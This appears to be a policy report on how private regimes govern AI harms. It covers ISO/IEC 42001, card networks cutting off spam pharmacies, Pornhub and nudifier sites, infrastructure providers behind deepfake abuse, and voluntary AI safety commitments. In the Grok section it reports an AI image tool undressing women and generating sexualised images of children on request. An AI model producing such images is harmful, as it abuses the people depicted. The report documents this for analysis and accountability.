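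The chemical industry later moved in that direction. By 2002, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it had replaced the codes with a management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal government report that credits the study with a direct role in the programme's reform. The code's worldwide reach was uneven. Associations in about 50 countries back Responsible Care, but in many countries an association's members do not have to adopt it, according to *Voluntary Codes*, a book on private governance.

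Outside audits are the obvious explanation for ISO 14001's better record, but the two studies cannot prove it. One measured breaches of the law and the other emissions, they covered different years, and firms joined the two schemes for different reasons. Auditors visited Mexico's forests every year and deforestation did not measurably change, which is a reason not to expect too much of audits alone.

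### Who writes the standards

Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argue in *The New Global Rulers* (2011) that when companies in different countries want different international standards, who wins depends in large part on how well each country's standards system fits ISO's. ISO has one member per country. Most European countries have one main standards body that collects companies' views and passes them on, so European firms tend to hear of proposals early and present a common position. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations, and American firms more often learn of a proposal when it is too late to change it.

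The American advantage in AI may matter more than this handicap, because large developers can afford to send experts to many committees. Cohen writes in *Networks, Standards, and Network-and-Standard-Based Governance* that private technology firms are well represented in the groups that write internet standards, and that these institutions suit the most active and best-funded participants. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) warn in *Regulating AI Agents* that industry's part in writing standards for the EU AI Act could weaken the law's limits on AI agents.

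A new or revised ISO standard needs the approval of two-thirds of the members that helped to draft it and three-quarters of all members voting. This offers some protection, because one developer cannot relax an ISO standard in a few weeks, as it can its own usage policy. It also cannot tighten one that quickly when a new danger appears.

### ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard

In December 2023 ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. According to CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, a company that follows the standard has to decide who is responsible for its AI, examine the risks, keep a record of its decisions, track how well the AI works and deal with any problems. Private firms audit companies against the standard, and a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has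 set requirements for those auditors since 2025.

CEPA lists Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as certificate holders, but their certificates cover different things. Anthropic (2025) says its certificate covers its AI management system. Microsoft (2025) announced one for its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the related Business Chat. IBM has one for its open-weight Granite language models. An audit can examine how IBM builds and releases these models, but not what people do with downloaded copies.

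It is unclear whether OpenAI holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement* (2026), by Bright Defense, a firm that sells help with such audits, reports that OpenAI claims the certificate on its security page. But OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, lists other audits but only two kinds of ISO standard, information security and privacy, and its *Trust Portal* does not mention ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI may have obtained the certificate recently, or some of these pages may be out of date.

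The certificate gives a corporate buyer evidence that an outsider has reviewed how the company manages AI, but it does not guarantee that others cannot misuse the company's models. A developer might find that a new model gives real help with planning a cyberattack, record the risk, name a responsible manager, decide that a modest filter is enough, and schedule a review. An auditor could find all of this in order without testing whether the model helps with hacking. A safety framework at least commits the developer to test for severe risks, although the developer usually decides what result would be too dangerous.

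A European standard may soon give companies a stronger incentive alongside the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The European standards bodies published it in July 2026, and it covers quality controls for providers of high-risk AI systems. Once the European Commission formally recognises it, companies that follow it will have a legal presumption of compliance with the corresponding parts of the AI Act, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not provide. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the European standard covers how a provider organises its work. EU legislators have postponed the high-risk rules it supports until December 2027 and August 2028.

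Nobody can yet repeat King and Lenox's test on AI developers, because there is no public register of the harm done with each company's models. Their study used a register of what every large plant released each year, including plants owned by non-members.

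## How card networks enforce rules on merchants in every country

Visa and Mastercard are card networks, companies that link banks worldwide and set the rules for taking their cards. An online shop with customers in America or Europe can hardly get paid without them, so they do not have to persuade it to join a scheme. Companies can more easily disregard some other private rules. The American chemical industry's association never expelled a company for ignoring its code, and a factory that dislikes ISO 14001 can do without a certificate.

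### One payment, step by step

Suppose a man in Ohio orders $80 of pills from a website run by people in Russia. The first six digits of his card number identify the bank that issued his card, called the issuing bank. The website sends the card number and the price to its acquiring bank, in this case in Azerbaijan, which lets it take card payments and is responsible to the card network for the website's conduct. The acquiring bank sends a request through Visa's network to the man's bank in Ohio, which approves or refuses it. An approval only reserves the money, and the banks usually transfer it about a day later. In practice the chain is often longer, as McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) explain in *Priceless*. Banks hire payment processors to run the transactions, and a payment company may take cards for many small merchants through one acquiring bank.

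The issuing bank, the processor and the acquiring bank can each stop a sale. The issuing bank sees the acquiring bank's identity, the amount and the merchant category code, a four-digit number for the type of business (5912 means a pharmacy). It can refuse a whole category, as American banks have done with some online gambling. The processor can drop the merchant. The acquiring bank can close the merchant's account, which ends all its card sales through that bank. Visa and Mastercard put pressure on the acquiring bank by fining it, raising the fines for repeated breaches and eventually taking away its right to sign up merchants.

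The acquiring bank also risks its own money, because it must cover the refund, known as a chargeback, if a customer disputes a payment and the merchant has vanished. Banks therefore charge merchants in risky trades 10% or more of each sale, while an ordinary shop might pay under 2%. They also commonly hold back a tenth of the revenue for 90 to 180 days. With a 180-day hold, a merchant that takes $1 million a month has about $600,000 held by the bank, and it can lose all of that after a criminal complaint.

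Card networks also monitor merchants. Mastercard, for example, acts when a merchant's chargebacks in a month reach both 100 and 1.5% of its transactions. The acquiring bank then faces fines, which it can normally pass on to the merchant. Mastercard also runs MATCH, a shared list of merchants that banks have dropped for reasons such as fraud, illegal sales or too many chargebacks. Banks must check the list before taking on a new merchant, and entries normally stay for five years. If a merchant loses its account in one country, banks elsewhere may therefore refuse it too.

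### Who took the money for spam

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), computer scientists in California, tested how much shops advertised by spam depend on acquiring banks. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010. They traced the sites that sold medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software to 45 sales programmes, which supplied the shops and paid spammers a commission. Then they ordered goods with Visa cards from an issuer that shared its records, so they could see which bank received each payment.

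Of 120 attempted test orders, 76 were approved, and 13 banks handled the approved orders. Three of those banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts, served the programmes behind more than 95% of the spam for these goods. The 95% figure assumes that every site in a programme used the bank seen in the test orders. Repeat orders supported this assumption, with two exceptions.

A spammer could replace a lost web address for under a dollar, but a new merchant account took days or weeks to set up. Over four months, many programmes changed banks, but only one new bank appeared. Levchenko and colleagues also doubted that selling these goods was illegal in every country where the banks operated. A card network's rules could still apply there because they bind the bank by contract. In 2010, however, the networks evidently did not enforce their rules strictly enough to stop the trade.

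### What happened when the accounts closed

Enforcement tightened in 2011, when Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk and required banks that signed new high-risk online merchants to have $100 million in equity capital. Brand owners also got a quicker way to complain. A company buys a fake of its own product and sends the evidence to the card network, which identifies the acquiring bank and tells it to act or face fines.

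McCoy and colleagues, a team that overlapped with Levchenko's, measured the results. Over about two years they tried to place 676 orders with 25 pharmacy and 15 software programmes, and 429 succeeded. They combined these with records of when brand owners complained. In all but a handful of cases, the merchant account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint. Accounts also fall out of use for other reasons, so the team compared what happened to accounts with and without a complaint.

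| Next order after an account fell out of use | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint | Pharmacy, no complaint | Pharmacy, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 18 | 2 | 49 | 3 |
| Went through another bank | 18 | 8 | 66 | 25 |
| No further order succeeded | 8 | 6 | 26 | 4 |
| Total accounts | 44 | 16 | 141 | 32 |

Complaints mostly led sellers to switch banks. Switching was expensive because sellers probably forfeited the money their old bank was holding, but a complaint alone rarely closed a pharmacy programme. Orders stopped succeeding after 13% of the pharmacy accounts that drew complaints and 18% of those that did not. For software, the shares were 38% and 18%, though the 38% is only six of 16 accounts. Some orders may have failed because the seller recognised a test buyer.

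The software campaign was more thorough than the table suggests. According to slides by Savage (2013), a co-author of both studies, Microsoft began complaining in November 2011, and 90% of the programmes selling counterfeit software shut down. New programmes closed quickly, and the surviving ones would not sell Microsoft's products. McCoy and colleagues credit the persistence of the complaints, which covered every software programme and followed each one to its new accounts. The pharmacy trade was larger and richer, and brand owners pursued it less systematically.

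The sellers adapted. Two software programmes stopped selling the complaining company's products and kept their banks, since only a brand's owner could complain about sales of that brand. Pharmacies began to sell Viagra under its generic name. Some asked buyers for identity documents to keep out investigators, and one advertiser complained that only about 10% of his orders now went through. By 2016, rogue processors were sharing blacklists of suspected test buyers, according to a talk by McCoy (2016).

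Visa's rule also made its information about payments less accurate. In 2010, close to 90% of the pharmacy payments in the sample had the correct category code. After Visa classified those codes as high-risk, banks and processors disguised more of the payments as cosmetics or groceries, and in the last two months of the study about 70% had the wrong code. One software seller ran its payments through a Spanish car rental agency. An AI developer that checks customers more closely when they declare a particular use can likewise expect some of them to declare a different one.

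Few buyers followed sellers to other ways of paying. Software programmes tried PayPal and Bitcoin without success. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) has better evidence, from the leaked database of vDOS, a site that knocked other websites offline for a fee. After researchers and police disrupted its PayPal payments, vDOS switched to Bitcoin, but customers who had used ordinary payment methods were unlikely to switch with it. Displacement (d in the earlier formula) was therefore low, even among people willing to pay for an attack. But the data cover only one site from 2014 to 2016, when paying in Bitcoin was less familiar than it is now.

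### Pornhub and the case against Visa

Trademark infringement has an obvious complainant, the trademark owner, who often has money to pursue a complaint. Victims of abusive videos had much less influence over the card networks until the press took up their case. On 4 December 2020 a New York Times column accused Pornhub of hosting videos of child abuse and non-consensual sex. Within days Mastercard, Visa and Discover blocked their cards on the site, CNN (2020) reported. Mastercard said its own investigation had confirmed the violations. Visa had not finished its investigation, according to the Associated Press story in TribLive.

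Pornhub's parent company, MindGeek, then removed more than 10 million unverified videos, over 80% of its content, according to a lawsuit's allegations summarised in *Serena Fleites v. MindGeek S.A.R.L., et al* (US District Court for the Central District of California, 2022). Pornhub had announced a ban on uploads by unverified users two days before the card networks withdrew, so press coverage had already forced some change. But PayPal had left a year earlier without any comparable effect, which suggests that the main card networks had a power that one smaller payment company lacked.

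Since October 2021, Mastercard has required banks to certify that adult sites check the age and identity of everyone who appears in or uploads a video, review content before publication, and resolve complaints of illegal content within seven business days. A site that takes Mastercard has to meet these requirements even where no law imposes them.

Serena Fleites was 13 when a sexual video of her appeared on Pornhub. She sued MindGeek, the site's owner, and Visa in 2021. Visa argued that it could not make MindGeek behave differently, but the judge wrote in July 2022 that Visa "quite literally did force MindGeek to operate differently". At that stage a court must accept the plaintiff's allegations as true, so the order did not find that Visa had done wrong. Even so, within a week Visa and Mastercard cut off MindGeek's advertising business, which had still been accepting cards and by Fleites's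 account brought in over half of MindGeek's revenue. Visa's *We do not tolerate the use of our network for illegal activity* (2022) explicitly attributes the company's action to the court's decision, although Visa disagreed with it.

In September 2025 another judge, Wesley Hsu, dismissed all the claims against Visa. He reasoned that continuing to serve a customer while knowing about its misconduct does not amount to a conspiracy, according to the law firm Buchalter's *Fleites v. MindGeek S.A.R.L. & Visa Inc* (2025). The plaintiffs amended their complaint, and on 9 July 2026 Hsu let the federal trafficking conspiracy claim proceed. Daily Journal's *Visa must face trafficking conspiracy claims over Pornhub payments* (2026) explains that they had strengthened their allegation that Visa gave Pornhub preferential treatment. According to Payments Dive, a claim under California's unfair competition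 law also survived, but Hsu permanently dismissed a separate civil conspiracy claim. Visa is a defendant in 14 related cases.

Pornhub's companies have agreed to pay $120 million to settle other victims' class actions, and Law360's *Pornhub Gets Initial Nod For $120M Child Content Class Deal* reports that a judge gave preliminary approval in November 2026. No court has yet held Visa liable, but the risk of liability still gives card networks a reason to police merchants more strictly, and their rules apply far beyond California.

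### Lawful content and the missing appeal

A card network risks fines, lawsuits and bad publicity if it tolerates an unlawful merchant, but loses only a few fees if it drops a lawful one. Critics say payment firms therefore suppress lawful content and give the people affected no hearing. When card networks cut off Pornhub, the company said hundreds of thousands of models relied on the site for their living. Many of them had presumably done nothing unlawful, but they lost card income along with the people who had uploaded abuse.

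The dispute spread to computer games in July 2025, after the Australian campaign group Collective Shout urged payment companies to stop serving shops that sold games depicting rape and incest. Valve, which runs Steam, the largest shop for computer games, banned content that might break the rules of payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed many adult games. The independent games shop itch.io hid all its adult games from search, including lawful ones, to protect its ability to take payments. About a week later it began to restore the free games, which do not require card payments.

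Mastercard replied that it had not evaluated any game or required any restriction, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Visa said it does not moderate what merchants sell, consistent with its 2022 statement that it does not make "moral judgments on legal purchases". Valve answered that Mastercard had refused to speak to it directly and had instead dealt with the processors and their banks, which cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage its brand.

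These accounts are compatible. Mastercard may never have looked at a game, and a bank that feared a fine may have read the rule broadly. But the rule weakens Mastercard's defence, because it also covers patently offensive images that lack serious artistic value, some of which are legal. The chain of contracts that gives the networks their reach also makes it hard to find out who made a decision. A game developer can complain to Steam, which blames the processor, which blames the bank, which blames Mastercard. By Buchanan and Keohane's test of accountability, this is worse than an AI company's usage policy, since a user banned by Anthropic at least knows which company to appeal to.

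### Why merchants cannot stay out

Visa's rules cost the spam pharmacies money even though, unlike certified forest owners and factories, they had no interest in a good reputation and had promised nothing. McCoy and colleagues cite an online pharmacy that received over 95% of its revenue through card networks. Its bank also needed Visa, which gave the bank a reason to enforce rules it might otherwise have had little interest in.

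Few private regimes have the card networks' power over merchants, which depends on two companies that cover most Western shoppers and broadly agree on what to forbid. That power shrinks where a substitute exists. When Visa and Mastercard suspended business in Russia in March 2022, cards from Russian banks kept working inside the country through a domestic payment system.

The card networks' rules also reach only those who charge money. A website that sells AI-generated fake nude images of real people needs a way to take payment, but someone who gives away an open-weight model does not.

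## Payment firms and other service providers against abusive AI services

Some websites charge a fee to turn a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. Others sell videos in which an AI tool has put an actor's or politician's face into a sex scene. Researchers call these images and videos non-consensual intimate imagery, and the undressing tools are known as nudifiers. Many of these businesses run on open-weight image models that the operators have downloaded and altered, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies cannot stop them. But the operators still need other companies to process their payments, register their domain names and host their sites, and any of those companies can drop them.

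### The size of the trade

Lakatos and Mantzarlis (2025), in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, reviewed 85 nudifier sites by hand and estimated that together they earned up to $36 million a year. That averages about $420,000 a site, so most are small businesses even at the top of the estimate, but they attract heavy traffic. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued 16 sites in August 2024, and his investigation found that they had received 200 million visits in the first half of that year, according to The Decoder's *San Francisco sues websites over non-consensual AI-generated deepfake porn*. That is about two million visits a month for each site, though one person may account for many of them.

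*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) notes that the images increasingly show private individuals, often people the maker knows from school or work. Lakatos and Mantzarlis cite a Save the Children survey in Spain in which one in five young people said someone had targeted them with a fake nude when they were minors.

Researchers find it easier to count public figures. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, including 46 women, or about one in six of the female members. They found manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women. The 50 also include members with weaker connections, such as the 22 who appeared on pages that put their biography or portrait beside a link to a nudifier.

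Nudifier sites use the same services as any small online business. Lakatos and Mantzarlis found signs that Amazon or Cloudflare hosted or delivered the pages of 62 of the 85 sites, and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. Some took card payments through PayPal, Telegram or the cryptocurrency companies Coinbase and Mercuryo.

### What Civitai changed to keep its card payments

Payment firms had their clearest effect on Civitai, a site where people share image models. Users upload altered models, some of which are made to reproduce one person's likeness, and other users spend a site currency called Buzz to make images with them. The technology news site 404 Media had repeatedly shown people using Civitai to make sexual images of real people without their consent, although Civitai is not a nudifier.

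In the spring of 2025, payment processors put pressure on Civitai, and the site banned images of incest, self-harm and several fetishes. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, it at first only made content using real people's likenesses harder to find and stopped anyone from earning money with it. Civitai therefore banned fictional incest outright before it banned models of identifiable women. Payment firms care about what could embarrass them or expose them to fines, and those priorities can differ from the victims'.

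The new rules did not satisfy Civitai's card processor. In *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), Civitai told its users that card payments would stop that Friday, but the processor left a day early. Civitai blamed payment companies that treat AI sites as high-risk if they allow adult content, even when it is legal and moderated. It said it had enough money to operate for months, urged users to buy annual memberships before card payments stopped, and promised cryptocurrency payments within a week, followed by bank transfers for Americans.

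In the same month, Civitai banned all models designed to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai cited new laws in the United States and Europe as well as payment processors, so the processors were not the only reason for the ban. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish nonconsensual intimate images, had become law in the United States on 19 May.

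Some users asked Civitai to drop its earlier restrictions because they had not prevented the loss of its card payments. Civitai refused because specialist processors would not begin talks unless the restrictions stayed in place. In July 2025 a rival site, Tensor.Art, "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities and also blamed payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

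These changes affected the two sites' users worldwide, including those in countries with no law on fake nudes. 404 Media expected Civitai's ban to hamper the trade "at least temporarily". Civitai could stop distributing a model of a particular woman, but it could not delete copies that people had already downloaded. Payment pressure changed the rules of two large sites, but it is harder to establish that the number of abusive images fell.

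### The attorneys general write to the payment companies

American state officials then asked payment companies to do the same to sellers everywhere. On 22 August 2025, 47 attorneys general from 44 states and three territories wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple. They asked each company to explain how, if at all, it found and cut off sellers of deepfake tools and images, and to commit to doing more (State Attorneys General, 2025). They complained that some sellers displayed the companies' logos on their pages. They wanted the companies to look for such sellers themselves, and cited the card networks' withdrawal from Pornhub and the processor's withdrawal from Civitai as precedents.

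The letter relied on the companies' own rules, which can reach a nudifier in Estonia through its bank. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires certain websites to remove an image within 48 hours of a victim's request, but according to Payment Expert's *US Attorneys General press payments firms to act on AI image monetisation* (2025), it puts no specific duty on payment networks. In a press release about the letter, South Carolina's attorney general told the companies to stop helping predators or "face potential legal consequences", a threat that the letter itself does not contain.

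Payments Dive asked all six companies for comment that week, but only Mastercard had answered by the time it published. It said it had "zero tolerance for unlawful activity" and investigated specific instances when it saw or heard of them. That is close to the complaint-driven approach that the attorneys general wanted the companies to go beyond. In October 2026, Shultz and colleagues were still asking the EU to legally require payment providers, app stores, web hosts and companies that register domain names to check for such sellers.

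### Grok and the payment companies

Four months after the letter, the payment firms faced the question of whether to act against a much larger company. In late December 2025 X, Elon Musk's social network, launched a feature that let users edit images with Grok, the chatbot made by his AI company xAI. Users soon began asking Grok to undress women and girls in other people's photographs. Grok was a closed model, so the company could have blocked these requests with a filter.

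The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found 101 sexualised images of children in a sample of 20,000 images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. From this it estimated that Grok had made about 23,000 such images in those 11 days, according to Briefly's *Payment processors were against CSAM until Grok started making it*, which excerpts a story in The Verge. The estimate implies that Grok made about 4.6 million images in total over that period.

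On 9 January 2026 X limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). The separate Grok app still let people make images without a subscription. The British government objected that X had only turned the making of unlawful images into a "premium service". The change also meant that payment companies were collecting money for subscriptions that included the tool. Some people argued that payment details would help identify offenders. Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, told Fortune (2026) that offenders could easily give false information or use temporary payment methods, and that payment details would help only after someone had made the image.

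The Verge contrasted the payment companies' response with their earlier, harsher treatment of sites that hosted child abuse images. Feedbagel's *Payment Processors' CSAM Enforcement Weakened*, a summary of the story, says it suggested that enforcement had weakened under Musk's influence. The companies may have put pressure on X in private, but the public result was very different from that for Pornhub, which lost its card payments within days of a newspaper column.

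One probable reason is that an X subscription pays for many lawful features, so a card network could not block payments for the image tool alone. X also earns money from advertising, and a dispute with Musk would harm a payment company more than a dispute with Civitai. If these reasons explain the difference, payment pressure is weakest against the companies whose tools reach the most people.

Governments and public anger did more than service providers. According to SpaceDaily, the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, and its spokesman said that charging for the feature did not solve the problem. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that X said on 14 January it had blocked all users, including subscribers, from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

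Grok's platform still hosted explicit AI-generated images after the block, according to an investigation described in June in IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). In November Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, alleging that the company deliberately gave Grok weaker safeguards to attract users (Harrison Dupré, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, 2026). X responded with a long statement about protecting children.

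### The companies that keep the sites online

A site that shows fake pornography for free and earns its money from advertising has no card payments to lose, but it still depends on other companies. In *The Backbone of Abuse*, published in the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety* in September 2026, Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale set out to identify these companies. Between 5 February and 19 March 2026 they examined 400 web addresses found through keyword searches and alerts. They identified 88 sites that hosted AI-generated non-consensual intimate images, including 38 dedicated to such images. Most of the 38 held thousands of abusive files, and more than a quarter held tens of thousands.

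Morgan, Farid and Nightingale then used web-analysis tools to identify the companies serving each site. The table shows the leading company for each service at the 38 dedicated sites, using counts from Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026). Some totals exceed 38 because a site can use several suppliers of the same service.

| Service | Leading company | Count |
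|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Cloudflare | 33 of 43 suppliers identified |
| Fast delivery of pages | Cloudflare | 34 of 54 suppliers identified |
| Directing a typed address to the site | Cloudflare | 34 of 39 suppliers identified |
| Security certificates | Google | 31 of 38 sites |
| Advertising | Google | 20 of 40 suppliers identified |
| Registration of the web address | Namecheap | 13 of 38 sites |
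| Email | Proton Mail | 6 of 19 suppliers identified |
| Software for managing the site | WordPress | 24 of 27 products identified |

The hosting figure may be inaccurate. Cloudflare often stands between a website and the computer that stores its files, so analysis tools may name Cloudflare as the host when it is another company. Even then, Cloudflare could stop serving the site, which might leave it slower and easier to attack.

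Google told 404 Media that it could not investigate without the names of the sites. It added that it bans advertising on such content and lets people request the removal of explicit images of themselves from its search results. Cole (2026) reports in *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds* that Cloudflare, Proton and Namecheap did not reply. All of these companies forbid customers to use their services for illegal activity.

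WordPress replied that it gives away open-source software and has no control over what people publish with it, much as the developer of an open-weight model has no control over downloaded copies. Farid answered that a related business, WordPress.com, hosts websites and so can take pages down.

Cloudflare can also drop customers voluntarily. According to Novaknown, Cloudflare's report for the first half of 2025 listed 1,475 terminations in cases of child sexual abuse material and no voluntary terminations of domains. Press coverage has prompted some action elsewhere. In 2024 WIRED found Google's sign-in on 16 nudifier sites, and after it asked questions, Apple and Discord closed developer accounts connected to sites it had examined. The following year, Lakatos and Mantzarlis found Google's sign-in on 53 sites in a different sample, so the publicity had not ended its use on nudifier sites.

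Search engines bring these sites many of their visitors. When Morgan, Farid and Nightingale searched Google for the names and addresses of the 38 dedicated sites, they found 34 of them within the first two pages of results. This is weak evidence of what someone who searches for a victim's name will see. ISD, a research institute that studies online abuse, searched for "deepnude", "nudify" and "undress app" on Google, Yahoo and Bing, and each search led to a tool within the first 20 results. It also found what looked like automated advertisements that used the names of defunct tools to attract their former users.

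### Seizing the web addresses

Police and prosecutors can act without waiting for a supplier to enforce its terms. On 14 September 2026 the Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced that it had seized the domain names of 12 websites under a court order. The sites published and sold sexual videos made with AI tools from images of about 1,200 real people, most of them women in public life. The seized addresses now show a notice from the office.

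*Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* (Lane, 2026) reports that the case began with one woman's complaint. *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) quotes the district attorney, Alvin Bragg, as saying that his office could act against any site "accessible from Manhattan". Here a local prosecutor is applying the effects doctrine. Bragg acknowledged that many more sites remained, and his office had charged no one. The New York law behind the seizures makes the offence a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in jail.

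U.S. federal authorities seized two web addresses, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, in June under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The sites had published hundreds of thousands of fake images and videos of women, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey. An American company runs the registry for all addresses ending in .com, so an American court can have one seized even if its operator and servers are abroad. American courts have less power over many other endings, including those of most countries.

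Lawsuits can bind the operators themselves, at least when a court can find them. San Francisco City Attorney Chiu announced that by June 2025 his case had helped to take ten nudifier sites offline, and that one company, Briver, had accepted a $100,000 penalty and a permanent ban on running such sites. By February 2026 he had sued the operators of 22 nudifiers (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*).

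An operator who loses a web address can register another, so Bragg's office is watching for the same sites under new names. A payment block may be harder to escape, as it was for the spam pharmacies. But Civitai's processor did not need the evidence or the judge that a court order requires, and it could also cut off lawful business.

Laws against the tools can also be too broad, but people can challenge them in court. Musk's side sued over a Minnesota law against nudifiers, which Techdirt criticises because it covers images of the inner thigh and applies even when the person in the picture consented. In September 2026 a judge ruled against Musk, partly because he had waited almost three months to sue. Civitai's users could not go to court when the site banned lawful fetish images to satisfy payment companies.

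### What gets around a payment block

Sellers can switch to cryptocurrency, as Civitai planned to do, but they may lose most of their customers, as the attack service vDOS did. Others use an intermediary. Lakatos and Mantzarlis found that some nudifiers took card payments through a company called Luxury Fintech. If a buyer uses a card to buy cryptocurrency that then goes to the nudifier, the card network may see only an ordinary purchase from a cryptocurrency company. Sellers could also disguise their trade with a false merchant category, as the online pharmacies did.

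Blocking card payments to an abusive AI service can also cut off people who use it for free, even if some paying customers find another way to pay. Suppose a nudifier has 100,000 users a month, of whom 2,000 pay $15 each and the rest use free trials. It earns $30,000 a month and spends $10,000 on servers. If it loses card payments and only a fifth of its paying customers switch to cryptocurrency, its income falls to $6,000, which no longer covers the servers. If the owner then closes the site, the 98,000 people on free trials lose access too.

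The block does not affect people who make the images on their own computers. Ding and Suresh (2025) describe open-source face-swapping models and nearly 200 nudifying programs that let people without technical skills make such images within minutes. Many of these tools are free. A teenager who uses one on a classmate's photograph neither pays nor sells anything, so a payment company will not find out who did it, though the school or the police may.

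Closed models can be abused too. Greig (2026) recalls in *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites* that Microsoft sued six developers for using its Azure OpenAI service to make intimate images of celebrities. But Microsoft could close the accounts and had records to take to court.

Payment pressure is therefore most useful against businesses that sell abusive images to casual customers, and against sites like Civitai that want to remain acceptable to card companies. It has little effect on sites funded by advertising, where advertising companies have more influence, and almost none on misuse that involves no sale. A government that wants to humiliate an opposition politician with a fake video can pay its own staff to make one and spread it for free. A gang that writes ransomware with an open-weight model collects the ransom in cryptocurrency, so it doesn't need a merchant account.

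## Which AI developers join voluntary safety regimes and which stay out

A voluntary safety regime applies only to the AI developers that choose to sign. Nobody has the power over AI developers that Visa has over websites that depend on card payments, which it can discipline even if they never agreed to its rules. Since 2023, developers have had at least seven regimes to choose from. Most large developers have joined some and stayed out of others, and some have broken promises they signed.

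### What each regime asks and who is in it

| Regime | What members promise | Members | Notable absentees | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Test models before release, protect unreleased weights, share information on risks, mark AI-generated content | 16 by July 2024, including Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | xAI, Mistral, Chinese developers | None of its own |
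| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | Joint safety research and, since 2025, exchange of information on threats | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | xAI, Mistral, Chinese developers | None published |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | Publish a safety framework and hold back models whose risks it cannot contain | 16 at first and 20 by early 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Apple | None |
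| China's AI safety commitments, December 2024 | Safety teams, adversarial testing, data security, openness about models | 17 at first, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Z.ai | Western developers | None of its own |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | Documentation, a copyright policy and, for the most advanced models, control of severe risks | 26 in August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI; xAI signed one chapter | Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | Fines under the AI Act for breaking the duties behind the code |
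| US pre-release review, August 2026 | Give the government a model for up to 30 days before release | No public list; OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended the launch meeting | Open-weight developers, reportedly outside its scope | None published |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Microsoft, Amazon, all foreign developers | None |

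The totals for the older regimes date from 2024 and 2025 and may have grown since. The Biden administration, which collected the 2023 commitments, left office in January 2025, and the Trump administration has set up two regimes of its own.

The promises vary greatly in strength. The strongest in the table was made in Seoul, where developers agreed to define the level at which a model's risks become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. But each company sets the level itself, and no one checks it.

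The EU code is much more detailed. A signatory with one of the most advanced models must report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must also keep the records for at least five years.

The Accord has fewer than 400 words and makes four substantive points (AFP, *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company monitors what its models can do in areas such as hacking, biology and chemical weapons, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent board committee receives the reports and sees that the company fixes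 any problems.

President Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Its text sets no penalties and at first set no deadlines. On 3 December 2026 the six companies agreed on deadlines with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before anyone outside it had examined a model.

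### Meta and xAI

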